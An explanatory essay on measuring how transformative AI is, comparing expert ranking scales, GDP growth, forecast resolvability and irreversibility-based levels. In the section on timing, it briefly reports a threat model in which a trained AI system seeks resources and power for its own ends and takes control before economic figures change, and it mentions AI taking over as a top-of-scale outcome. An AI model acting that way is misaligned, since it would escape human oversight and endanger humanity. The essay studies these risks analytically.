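# Measuring how transformative a technology is: expert scales, economic growth, labor share and energy use

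## What it means to measure a transformative technology

A transformative technology changes how a whole society lives and works. Farming, steam power and electricity are the usual examples. For about ten years, people who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have used the phrase "transformative AI" for systems that might bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects published forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, which range from 2027 to 2047. Part of this spread reflects real disagreement about AI, and part comes from measurement, because the forecasters were not all predicting the same event.

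The autumn of 2026 shows how much the choice of measure matters. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that month in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That same week, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put US output growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, not far above the average of 3.1% since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).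 The International Monetary Fund expected world growth of 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

AI was solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics while economies grew at an ordinary pace. Some economists expect this to continue for a while. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) hold that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. On their view, whether AI is "transformative" depends on whether one measures the abilities of the machines or the output of the economy.

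### A size without a respect

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the definition of transformative AI that most later writers borrow: AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition doesn't say how to measure such a transition. Karnofsky was explaining how Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, thought about AI, and wanted a term for AI's effect on the world, whereas older terms such as "human-level AI" describe what a machine can do. A system might have an enormous effect through a few superhuman skills, such as surveillance or generating and testing scientific hypotheses, while lacking many human abilities. Open Philanthropy later published a note to clarify the "extremely large magnitude" it had in mind.

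A measure of magnitude has to specify which changes it counts, because the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed different things. Farming turned bands of hunter-gatherers into large settled populations. The industrial revolution mechanized manufacturing and coincided with sharp changes in physical health, economic well-being, the capacity to make war and energy capture, which is all the energy a society takes from its surroundings. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) lists these changes and concludes that it is still unclear what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. An AI that ended most disease might match the industrial revolution in health but fall well short of it in output, while AI weapons might match it only in the capacity to make war.

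Karnofsky saw that his short definition left a lot to judgment, so he added a longer one, under which an AI is transformative if it meets any one of three tests. The first is that it could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing another technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is that it can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is that it is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance or weapons technology.

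Only the test about jobs and wages contains a number. The tests about science and about weapons both repeat the phrase they were meant to explain, a transition comparable to the two revolutions, so they are just as vague. The test about jobs concerns what AI *could* do at a given price, regardless of what employers actually have it do, so an AI could pass it without any economic statistic changing. Karnofsky calls the longer definition "far from precise" and adds that neither definition strictly implies the other.

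The gap is wide enough for people with quite different expectations to use the same word. For Growiec and Prettner, transformative AI performs *every* economically valuable task better than people do, so it could automate all human labor. They quote Karnofsky's sentence as a statement of the same idea, but the two differ, because a system able to do the work behind 60% of the world's wages would pass Karnofsky's test about jobs and fail theirs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor require much less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they count electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change.

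Economists use "general purpose technology" to mean a technology that starts with much room for improvement, spreads to many uses and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, since light bulbs and telephones both depend on it. It would probably fall short of Karnofsky's standard. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that electricity alone did not change the nature of civilization as farming did, and that it does not seem to have changed measures of human well-being as much as the industrial revolution did. The category also leaves out inventions that transform a single domain. Few people would call nuclear weapons a general purpose technology, though they permanently changed war and diplomacy.

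The part about further inventions matters most for measurement. A factory owner who buys an electric motor gains little until someone redesigns the factory around it. Growiec and Prettner describe a "J-curve" in which productivity may stagnate or even fall while firms rearrange their work around a new technology, and rises afterwards. We would therefore expect slow growth in the early years both if AI were a general purpose technology on the way to large effects and if its effects were going to stay small.

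### Ranks and quantities

Filling the gap in Karnofsky's definition means choosing a scale, and different kinds of scale permit different arithmetic. An ordinal scale ranks things without giving the distance between them. For example, finishing places in a marathon show that the winner beat the runner in second place, but not by how much. A ratio scale, such as weight, has equal units and a true zero, so we can say that a ten-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a five-kilogram one.

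When experts rank AI among the great inventions of history, they use an ordinal scale. An expert who puts AI at level eight of ten is claiming that it outranks the inventions at level seven, but not by how much. Anyone who averages these answers treats the steps between levels as equal, which an ordinal scale does not justify.

Economic measures are quantities, so they can be used in calculations. Real GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a period, adjusted for price changes. Gross world product (GWP) is the equivalent for the whole world. The labor share is the part of income that workers receive as pay and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of things like machines, buildings and software. If output multiplies by *k* over *n* years, its average yearly growth rate is *k*^(1/*n*) − 1. Moll and Imas use this conversion to test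 people's intuitions. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in the same period.

Even on a ratio scale, someone has to decide where "transformative" begins, for example at 10% or 30% growth. This decision is a judgment, just as an expert's ranking is, but forecasters can make it once, in public, before anyone knows the outcome.

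### Forecasts that someone can settle

Someone who forecasts that "AI will soon transform the economy" never has to admit a mistake, because they can later choose a longer meaning of "soon" or a weaker meaning of "transform". Forecasters call a question resolvable when a stated source or procedure will settle it by a stated date, and this forecast would need several changes to meet that standard.

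"Transform" has to become an event that either happens or does not. Moll and Imas point to a bet that offers a candidate: they have put money on US real GDP per head growing by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Turned around, the event is a single year of growth at 15% or more, and the bet also replaces "soon" with a date. The question then needs a source, and naming the agency is not enough. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, and about a month later at 4.3%. Had a question asked whether growth would exceed 4% "according to the Bureau", the answer would have been no in October and yes in November. Finally, the question needs a fallback in case the source disappears or changes its methods. The repaired version might read:

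> Will US real GDP per head grow by 15% or more in any calendar year from 2027 through 2033? The answer will be based on the Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual figures as they stand on December 31, 2034, or on the International Monetary Fund's figures if the Bureau no longer publishes them. If neither publishes figures, three economists whom both sides have named in advance will decide by majority vote.

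The fallback is useful because much else would have changed in a year of 15% growth, perhaps including the agencies that count output.

The new question is narrower than the old forecast. If AI cured most diseases while the economy grew at 5%, the answer would be no. The answer could also be yes without any help from AI, if the economy were rebounding from a very deep slump. Someone who cares about the original idea has to decide whether the new question captures enough of it.

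Karnofsky's own forecast makes the opposite trade-off. It gives at least a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years (by 2036), and it keeps the full breadth of the idea but names no source for settling whether the forecast came true. Karnofsky offered the longer definition partly to help readers imagine how they might decide, "by their own judgment", whether such AI had arrived. Two careful people could look at the same world in 2036 and disagree about whether it had arrived, without either misapplying the definition.

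### Measures that move in time

People also use measures to decide when to act, and many of the most time-sensitive decisions about AI concern alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people actually want, including in situations nobody foresaw. Growiec and Prettner use the word for the fit between an advanced AI's goals and the long-run flourishing of humankind, which they distinguish from the present-day training that makes a chatbot produce fewer unwanted answers. They argue that once AI systems take over the key decisions in society, people will no longer be able to step in and correct a mistake in the systems' goals, so alignment has to succeed before then. How much weight this deserves is disputed, and Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as one defense among many and consider society's resilience more neglected.

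Alignment is *decision-critical* during the period when choices about it can still change the outcome and waiting removes options. These choices include how much to spend on research, which tests to require by law and whether to hold back a finished system. The period ends at the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk.

Even an excellent measure can miss that period. An upstream river gauge is a *leading* indicator of floods in a town. Its reading rises hours before the water arrives, though sometimes no flood follows. The insurers' count of flooded houses is a *lagging* indicator. It is far more exact, but it comes too late to help a family decide whether to leave.

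National output may lag as the insurers' count does. After a laboratory trains a new system, firms try it out and slowly rearrange their work, production rises, and then statisticians publish an estimate and revise it. Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase they borrow from the economist Milton Friedman. Suppose that in 2029 a laboratory builds a system that is dangerous if misaligned, and growth takes off in 2035. A forecaster who had named 2035 would have been right about growth, but anyone who waited for the growth figures before acting on alignment would have been six years late.

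The forecast would have existed all along, and a decision-maker who knew the length of the lag could have counted back from the forecast. But this is hard when lags are variable as well as long.

How late the economic measures would be also depends on how AI might take control. Growiec and Prettner describe two routes. In the first, firms and governments gradually hand over decisions because automation is cheaper and their rivals are automating. Adoption then comes before the loss of control, so output or the labor share might change while people can still act. In the second, training may produce a capable system that seeks resources and power for its own ends. Such a system could take control before AI was widely used in the economy, so growth figures might still look normal a month earlier.

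Two criteria therefore apply to any measure of how transformative AI is, whether it is an expert ranking, output growth, the labor share or energy use. The first is whether a forecast stated in that measure can be settled by a known date, in a way that people who disagreed beforehand would accept. The second is whether the measure changes early enough to inform decisions about alignment.

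## The Technological Richter Scale in an expert panel

One way to measure AI is to rank it among the inventions of the past. Nate Silver, a statistician and writer known for election forecasts, proposed such a ranking in the book *On the Edge* (2024) and named it the Technological Richter Scale (TRS), after the scale for earthquakes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, a commentary on the book, quotes Silver's account of the ten levels:

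| Level | What belongs there | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed idea | A thought in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that someone uses but never spreads | A family's own way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | Any first sale |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, the leading windshield wipers |
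| 6 | A contender for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the videocassette recorder or VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on daily life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | A contender for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
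| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the whole planet | Human dominance of the Earth, or AI taking that position from humans |

Some of these placements are debatable, such as placing printing a full level above electricity. But the order is easy to understand, and people can use it without knowing economics.

### Tenfold steps without a unit

Silver borrows two properties from the earthquake scale that the physicist Charles Richter created in 1935. The scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the size of the earthquake by ten. Larger earthquakes are also rarer, and those of magnitude 7 occur about a tenth as often as those of magnitude 6. On the same pattern, a level 8 technology would have ten times the impact of a level 7 and appear about a tenth as often.

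The Richter scale for earthquakes is based on a measured quantity. A seismograph records the movement of the ground, and the magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the height of the recorded wave, adjusted for the distance to the earthquake, so each additional unit means a wave ten times as high. The energy released grows by a factor of about 32 per unit, so Silver's description of a magnitude 7 as "ten times more powerful" than a 6 is loose. Seismologists who disagree about an earthquake's magnitude can compare their recordings.

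Silver doesn't say what quantity grows tenfold between a level 7 invention and a level 8. It might be money, lives, hours of the day or some weighted mixture of these. Taken literally, the tenfold steps also seem to understate the impact of electricity relative to the VCR. The VCR is rated about 6.85 and electricity between 8 and 9, so electricity would have had between 10^(8 − 6.85) and 10^(9 − 6.85) times the impact of the VCR, or roughly 14 to 140 times.

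Rarity is easier to apply because people can count inventions, and Silver builds it into labels such as technology of the year, of the decade and of the century. But rarity only ranks inventions; it does not measure how much more one matters than another. The greatest invention of a thousand years would be equally rare whether it mattered twice as much as the greatest invention of an ordinary century or a thousand times as much. The TRS is therefore an ordinal scale, although it is described in logarithmic terms.

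### Blockchain against the microwave oven

No instrument can measure where an invention belongs on the scale, so people have to argue about it. Silver puts blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz finds this absurd. He accepts credit cards and mobile phones as 7s and thinks either could plausibly be an 8, but he denies that blockchain is comparable to them, or even that it matters more than the microwave.

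To check this judgment, Mowshowitz ran a poll comparing blockchain with several of Silver's level 6 inventions. Blockchain lost so badly that he moved it down to a low 6 at best. Microwave ovens then lost heavily to established level 7 inventions. Electricity easily beat the internet and automobiles, which are also at level 8. Mowshowitz thought the voters underrated credit cards, at least if debit cards count as well.

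A poll of this kind can correct a ranking of technologies, but it doesn't measure the gaps between them. Blockchain's heavy defeat shows that most voters ranked it lower, but not how much less impact it had. To estimate the gap, Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the AI model Claude that microwave ovens have saved people time worth $4.5 trillion, and compares it with the total market value of all cryptocurrencies, about $2 trillion. The comparison is rough because the first figure adds up savings over decades and the second is a price at a single moment. It also measures something different from Silver's scale, as nuclear weapons would fall far short of level 9 if technologies were rated by hours saved.

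### The panel and its question

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to judge them, turned Silver's ranking into a survey question. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute asks the same people forecasting questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the panel and what its members predicted in the first three surveys.

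The panel's organizers looked for people whom a policymaker would be likely to consult: highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks. At least one of the three surveys was completed by 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. An expert who answers every survey for a year receives $2,000, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each. For comparison, the organizers put the same questions to 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of highly accurate forecasts, and to about 1,400 members of the American public.

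The institute's lists held the names of about 4,000 experts, of whom 280 completed a survey. Some 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which worry about catastrophic AI risk is common, compared with 14% of the people first invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave the underrepresented groups more weight to compensate, and the main results hardly changed. However, weighting can correct only for traits that the institute recorded, so it would not help if, for example, the busiest people at the laboratories had distinctive views and never answered surveys.

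In the TRS question, panelists assign probabilities to levels 5 through 10 for AI's "net impact on human society" at the end of 2040, judged against "the impact of past technological events". Each panelist's probabilities add up to 100%. The institute describes the scale as "roughly logarithmic" and shortens Silver's descriptions. At level 9 it lists agriculture, the wheel and the Industrial Revolution but leaves out nuclear weapons. At level 10 it gives only the rise of humans, without Silver's example of AI taking control.

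The examples for level 9, agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, are also the two events in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The probability a panelist puts on level 9 or higher is therefore roughly their probability that transformative AI will have arrived by the end of 2040.

The institute will not score that forecast. It listed a source and a procedure for resolving the other questions, but for this one it wrote, "This question will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective." Instead, it offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations. It plans to poll the panel in December 2030 on another question in the survey, about the general pace of AI progress, but made no such plan for the TRS.

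Answers to one of LEAP's other questions can be scored for accuracy, which will never be possible for the TRS answers. In the second survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of 2027. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the institute counts the proof, a panelist who said 10% gets (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who said 60% gets 0.16. One event does not show that 10% was an unreasonable forecast, but scores over many questions separate good forecasters from bad ones.

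Murphy and colleagues hope to get around this indirectly. Once enough of the short-range questions have answers, they can see which panelists were accurate and what those panelists believe about the long run. An early check used some members of the public whose forecasting accuracy the institute knew from earlier studies. It was not very informative, because their accuracy correlated only weakly with their predictions about AI. Accuracy about mathematics in 2027 may also be poor evidence of accuracy about society in 2040, if AI's abilities and its effects diverge as much as economists like Moll and Imas expect.

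### From 2025 to 2026

In the first round, in the summer of 2025, experts on average gave AI a 63% chance of reaching level 8 or higher by 2040 and a 32% chance of reaching level 9 or higher. They gave a 16% chance to levels 5 and 6, at which AI would be no more important than the VCR. The public gave AI a 43% chance of reaching level 8 or higher and a 22% chance of reaching level 9 or higher. Superforecasters' estimates fell between those of the two groups.

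The institute repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' new averages as 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters averaged 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The experts' total for level 9 or higher rose from 32% to 35%, and their total for level 8 or higher rose from 63% to 70%.

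These numbers are high for events meant to be so rare. A technology of the millennium should appear in about 1.5% of 15-year periods, so an expert who gives AI a 35% chance of becoming one by 2040 evidently considers the historical rate a poor guide to AI.

Panel membership changes between surveys, so a new average can reflect new people as well as new opinions. The institute therefore also compared the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. It reduced each person's probabilities to a single expected level and averaged these levels across each group:

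| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of these experts who considered level 8 most likely also rose, from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from level 7 in 2025 to level 8.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that repeated surveys of one panel may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. This panel's answers seem to contain a lot of both. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level. Because each level is a tenfold step, about a quarter of the participants changed their estimate of AI's impact by a factor of more than ten in nine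 months. These large movements up and down mostly cancel, leaving the rise in the averages.

Some of this instability probably comes from the levels themselves. The written explanations from 2025 show that panelists disagreed about what level AI had already reached. Many panelists with high forecasts thought it had reached level 7, and some argued for level 8, because AI was already affecting geopolitics, energy planning and education. Panelists with low forecasts often put the AI of 2025 at level 5 or 6 and saw it as essentially an extension of the internet. A panelist who moved from 7 to 8 may therefore have learned something about AI's future, or may only have reassessed how much past technologies such as credit cards changed the world.

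The second round also closed six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so these figures do not reflect any reaction the panelists had to the autumn's results.

### What happens when people average the levels

An average of 8.06 makes AI sound about as important as electricity. The experts' own probabilities imply something quite different if Silver's tenfold steps are real. Set the impact of a level 8 technology at 1, so that a level 9 has an impact of 10 and a level 10 an impact of 100. The expected impact is each level's impact multiplied by its probability, added up:

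0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 0.35 + 2.4 + 11 = 13.75

The remaining 30% of the probability is on levels 5 to 7 and adds at most 0.03 to the total, which is about 13.8 times the impact of a level 8 technology. Level 10 accounts for 80% of that total, though it has only 11% of the probability.

The average level of 8.06 converts to an impact 10^0.06, or about 1.15, times that of a level 8. The two results differ by a factor of 12 because levels are logarithms. A level 10 technology has a hundred times the impact of a level 8, but it counts for only two points more in an average of levels. The average comes from the experts who answered both times, and the probabilities come from everyone in the 2026 round. The difference in respondents explains little of the gap, because with 35%, 24% and 11% on the top three levels, the average level cannot exceed 8.16, which converts to 1.45 times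 the impact of a level 8.

The superforecasters' average of 7.89 converts to 0.78 times the impact of a level 8 technology such as electricity, but their probabilities give an expected impact of about 11 times that of a level 8 technology.

The 13.8 figure depends on a step size that nobody has measured, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the panel's view of AI. The same probabilities would give an expected impact of about 2.1 if each level had three times the impact of the one below, and over 1,100 if each had a hundred times the impact. The calculation also counts the size of an impact without considering whether it is good or bad. Silver treats a level 10 outcome as about equally likely to be extremely good or extremely bad, and Mowshowitz thinks the odds are worse. The institute's phrase "net impact" leaves unclear how panelists should treat harm. One might rate a catastrophe 10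 because it is enormous, while another might subtract the harms from the benefits.

Reporting the probability at or above a given level avoids most of this problem. The statement "Experts give a 35% chance of level 9 or higher" relies only on the order of the levels, so it holds for any step size. This approach also shows the probability of the highest levels, such as the 11% on level 10, which is more useful than an average to someone deciding how much to spend on precautions.

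The panel puts more than twice as much probability on level 9 as on level 10. Mowshowitz would expect a different distribution, because he finds it hard to imagine a world in which AI stops at 9. He thought in 2024 that the AI of the day was enough to guarantee an 8 eventually, once costs fell and people learned to use it, and that any substantial advance beyond the next generation of models would take AI into the 9s. He thought AI that capable would probably be superintelligent or able to help build something that is, so a 9 would soon become a 10.

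The date in the question explains part of this, since AI could reach level 9 in 2039 and still be rising at the end of 2040. The rest looks like real disagreement. Many panelists with low forecasts expect AI to hit bottlenecks in energy, chips and factories that better software cannot easily remove, and these limits could hold AI at the level of agriculture for a long time. If Mowshowitz is right and all of the 24% belongs at level 10, the expected impact under tenfold steps rises from 13.8 to about 35.

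### Where a ranking helps

The TRS is vague, but it captures effects that economic statistics would not. Silver, for example, places nuclear weapons at level 9 because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity, though he concedes that they have had little obvious effect on daily life in a country under a superpower's protection. A panelist can likewise give AI a high level because it might entrench a dictatorship or upset the military balance, even while expecting output to grow at an ordinary pace.

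In his reasoning about nuclear weapons, Silver also counts harm that has not happened. By the same logic, an AI system able to seize control would rank high before it did anything. The institute refers to the impact that AI "achieves", so it is unclear whether panelists should count such a danger.

Because the scale is so broad, a number alone does not show which effects a panelist had in mind. Even the top of the scale has more than one meaning. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay about very large changes expected within about 50 years, uses "Richter 10.0 AI" for a combination of AI that can do almost anything people can, similarly capable robots, and great advances in materials and manufacturing. Humans might remain in charge in that scenario, whereas Silver's own example of a 10 is AI taking over.

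The explanations that LEAP collects along with the numbers partly offset this problem. One panelist puts AI at level 9 because it could replace most human labor and force societies into a new economic system. Another doubts that AI can supply much that the average citizen wants, such as better and cheaper healthcare. This disagreement does not follow profession. Across LEAP's questions about AI progress, Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairings, and only 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than the 5% expected by chance.

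Mowshowitz values the scale for a similar reason. He observes that most people who argue that AI will turn out fine expect it to stop at around level 8, and don't believe that humanity would come safely through a level 10. He wishes they would say so, because someone who expects an 8 can still agree that a 9 or a 10 would be very dangerous, and the two sides could then debate how far AI will go.

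## Levels defined by irreversible change, and levels settled by a vote

Silver defines his levels by examples, such as electricity, but there is no rule for when AI has matched one, and nobody has the job of deciding. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give a rule for their own three levels of transformative AI. In other survey questions, the Forecasting Research Institute leaves the decision to a panel of experts, who will vote.

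### Change that nobody can undo

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that society could not go back after nuclear weapons, electricity or the industrial revolution, though the three differ greatly in scale. They call this *practically irreversible change*, adapting a definition by Aviel Verbruggen. By that definition, the effects of an irreversible change last a long time, and people cannot undo it, or could do so only at enormous cost. The change also creates, damages or destroys something that has no working substitute. They include the word "practically" because nobody can prove that a change is irreversible in theory. A change counts as practically irreversible if, once it has happened, no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it.

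Electricity passes the test because removing it would disrupt hospitals and trade and probably kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons pass because they changed the incentives of great powers. Even if every government dismantled its warheads, each would still know how to build more and would know that its rivals could too.

The three levels add further conditions to this test:

| Level | What the AI could lead to | Historical comparison |
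|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same, but extreme enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically, or to reverse trends that people had thought practically irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

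The names can be misleading because Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs on the top level, not the middle one. The middle level differs from the bottom one in breadth (how many parts of life change) and from the top one in extremity (how large the change is for its time).

A single scale for breadth and extremity is hard to apply to a technology that has much of one and little of the other. Silver ranks nuclear weapons above electricity because they could destroy humanity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank nuclear weapons below electricity because the weapons affected fewer domains. An AI weapon that changed only warfare, even catastrophically, would therefore be on their lowest level. They acknowledge that they chose, "for pragmatic reasons", examples in which breadth and extremity rise together.

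A definition based on irreversibility alone also includes changes that hardly matter. Typists still use the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from an 1878 patent, although many people think other layouts are better. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give it as a harmless example of lock-in, where a technology is so widespread that switching becomes extremely difficult. Nobody would call a keyboard layout transformative, so someone still has to judge whether the domain being changed is important enough.

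### Who could certify it, and when

A judge would have to show that no group could undo a change to certify it as practically irreversible. The best evidence would be serious attempts that failed, but people rarely try to undo the largest changes. Nobody has tried to run a modern country without electricity, so our confidence that it would go badly comes from imagining it.

Whether a change counts as irreversible can also depend on how much of the world the judge considers. South Africa built a small nuclear arsenal and later dismantled it, which reversed the change in its own armed forces but not the change nuclear weapons had made to relations between the great powers.

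Recognizing a permanent change early enough to act on it is harder still. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it proposed that an international authority take control of atomic energy, so a panel of historians meeting that year could hardly have certified that the change was permanent. By 1960, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, the case was much stronger, but the time for decisions that might have prevented the change had long passed.

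Even if a panel waits before certifying a change as irreversible, its judgment might not stay correct, because what is practically irreversible depends on the tools people have. For example, better AI in 2040 might make it possible to reverse a change certified in 2030. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that radically transformative AI could erase inequalities left by colonialism that had seemed locked in, though it could also strengthen them.

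They avoid some of the delay by defining the levels in terms of *potential*. An AI technology qualifies if it could lead to the change, whether or not it has. They thought that surveillance systems and drone swarms might reach the lowest level through wider use of existing AI alone. This definition helps in deciding what to watch, but it makes forecasts harder to settle, because people can still insist that a surveillance system could have entrenched a government even if it never did.

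Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that AI might not move through the levels in order, because a sudden innovation could have radical effects without a smaller transformation first as a warning. They also concede that claims about which AI developments lead to which level are likely to be "highly subjective and uncertain", and suggest pooling expert opinions as one remedy.

### A vote on three scenarios

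LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, included a question that a pool of experts will settle. Panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. They predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the closest to reality when that date arrived.

The descriptions cover what AI can do, regardless of how much people use it. Murphy and colleagues count a capability as achieved when some AI system has it at a computing cost no higher than a 2025 professional's pay for the same working time. The system must usually also be at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living. These are some of the capabilities they list:

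| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, but rarely a new solution to a difficult problem | Rapid advances in areas such as solar cells, though no revolutions | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
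| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after ordinary editing | A novel of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do these chores in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel, or another with a similar mix of professions, which scenario fits best. Unlike a claim about irreversible change, this question will be settled on a set date, by a set procedure and by a known type of panel. Because the question is about capabilities, the panel can answer it before AI's effects appear in economic statistics.

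Voters will still need judgment because each scenario describes progress in several areas. If AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2030, it will have exceeded the slow scenario's description of research, but household robots may still be clumsy. Voters would then have to decide how much weight to give each area, and they may decide differently. The outer categories are also open-ended, so a voter has to choose "slow" even if they think AI has barely improved since 2025, and "rapid" even if they think it is vastly superhuman.

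### What an expected 23% means

On average, experts expected 23% of the votes to go to "rapid", 49% to "moderate" and 28% to "slow". But when the institute published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented the result as the odds experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline.

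Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, spotted the mistake. The pseudonymous writer titotal set out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why a share of votes is not a probability, and the institute corrected its wording within weeks.

Two panelists with very different beliefs could both answer 23%. One is certain that exactly 23% of the votes will go to "rapid", and so sees no chance of it winning, since 23% cannot be the largest of three shares that add up to 100%. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will advance so far that everyone votes "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. This panelist's expected share is also 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%, but they give "rapid" a 23% chance of winning.

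Most panelists would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *p* be a panelist's probability that progress will really be rapid. Let *a* be the share of voters they expect to choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share they expect to choose it anyway if it is not. The expected share of votes, *s*, is

*s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *p* is 23%, *a* is 85% and *b* is 20%, the panelist should predict that about 35% of voters will choose "rapid". If a panelist with the same view of the voters answers 23%, then *p* = (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.20), or a little under 5%. *p* could also be above 23%, if the panelist expects many voters to miss rapid progress when it happens. An answer of 23% matches *p* if the panelist trusts the voters completely, so that *a* is 100% and *b* is zero.

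The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Murphy and colleagues score estimates of this kind by squared error, which rewards people for reporting the average of the outcomes they expect. For the panelist who foresees either unanimity or no votes, an answer of 23 has an expected squared error of 1,771, compared with 2,300 for an answer of 0. If the institute scored by the size of the error without squaring it, 0 would be the better answer, with an expected error of 23 points compared with about 35 for an answer of 23. The same beliefs would then produce a published figure of 0% instead of 23%.

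The correction to the report did not change the answers panelists had already given. titotal suspects that many of them gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of a predicted vote share, because the scenarios filled more than three pages and no reminder of the question followed them. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted making this mistake. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of predicted vote shares and probabilities, in unknown proportions.

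### Predicting opinion

Even if the voting question were worded better, a forecaster who wants to do well would have to predict what experts will think in 2030, which may differ from what AI can do. titotal imagines two people who both say there is a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid". One thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel to recognize it. The other thinks the panelists will answer at random whatever happens. They give the same answer even though they disagree about almost everything the survey is meant to measure.

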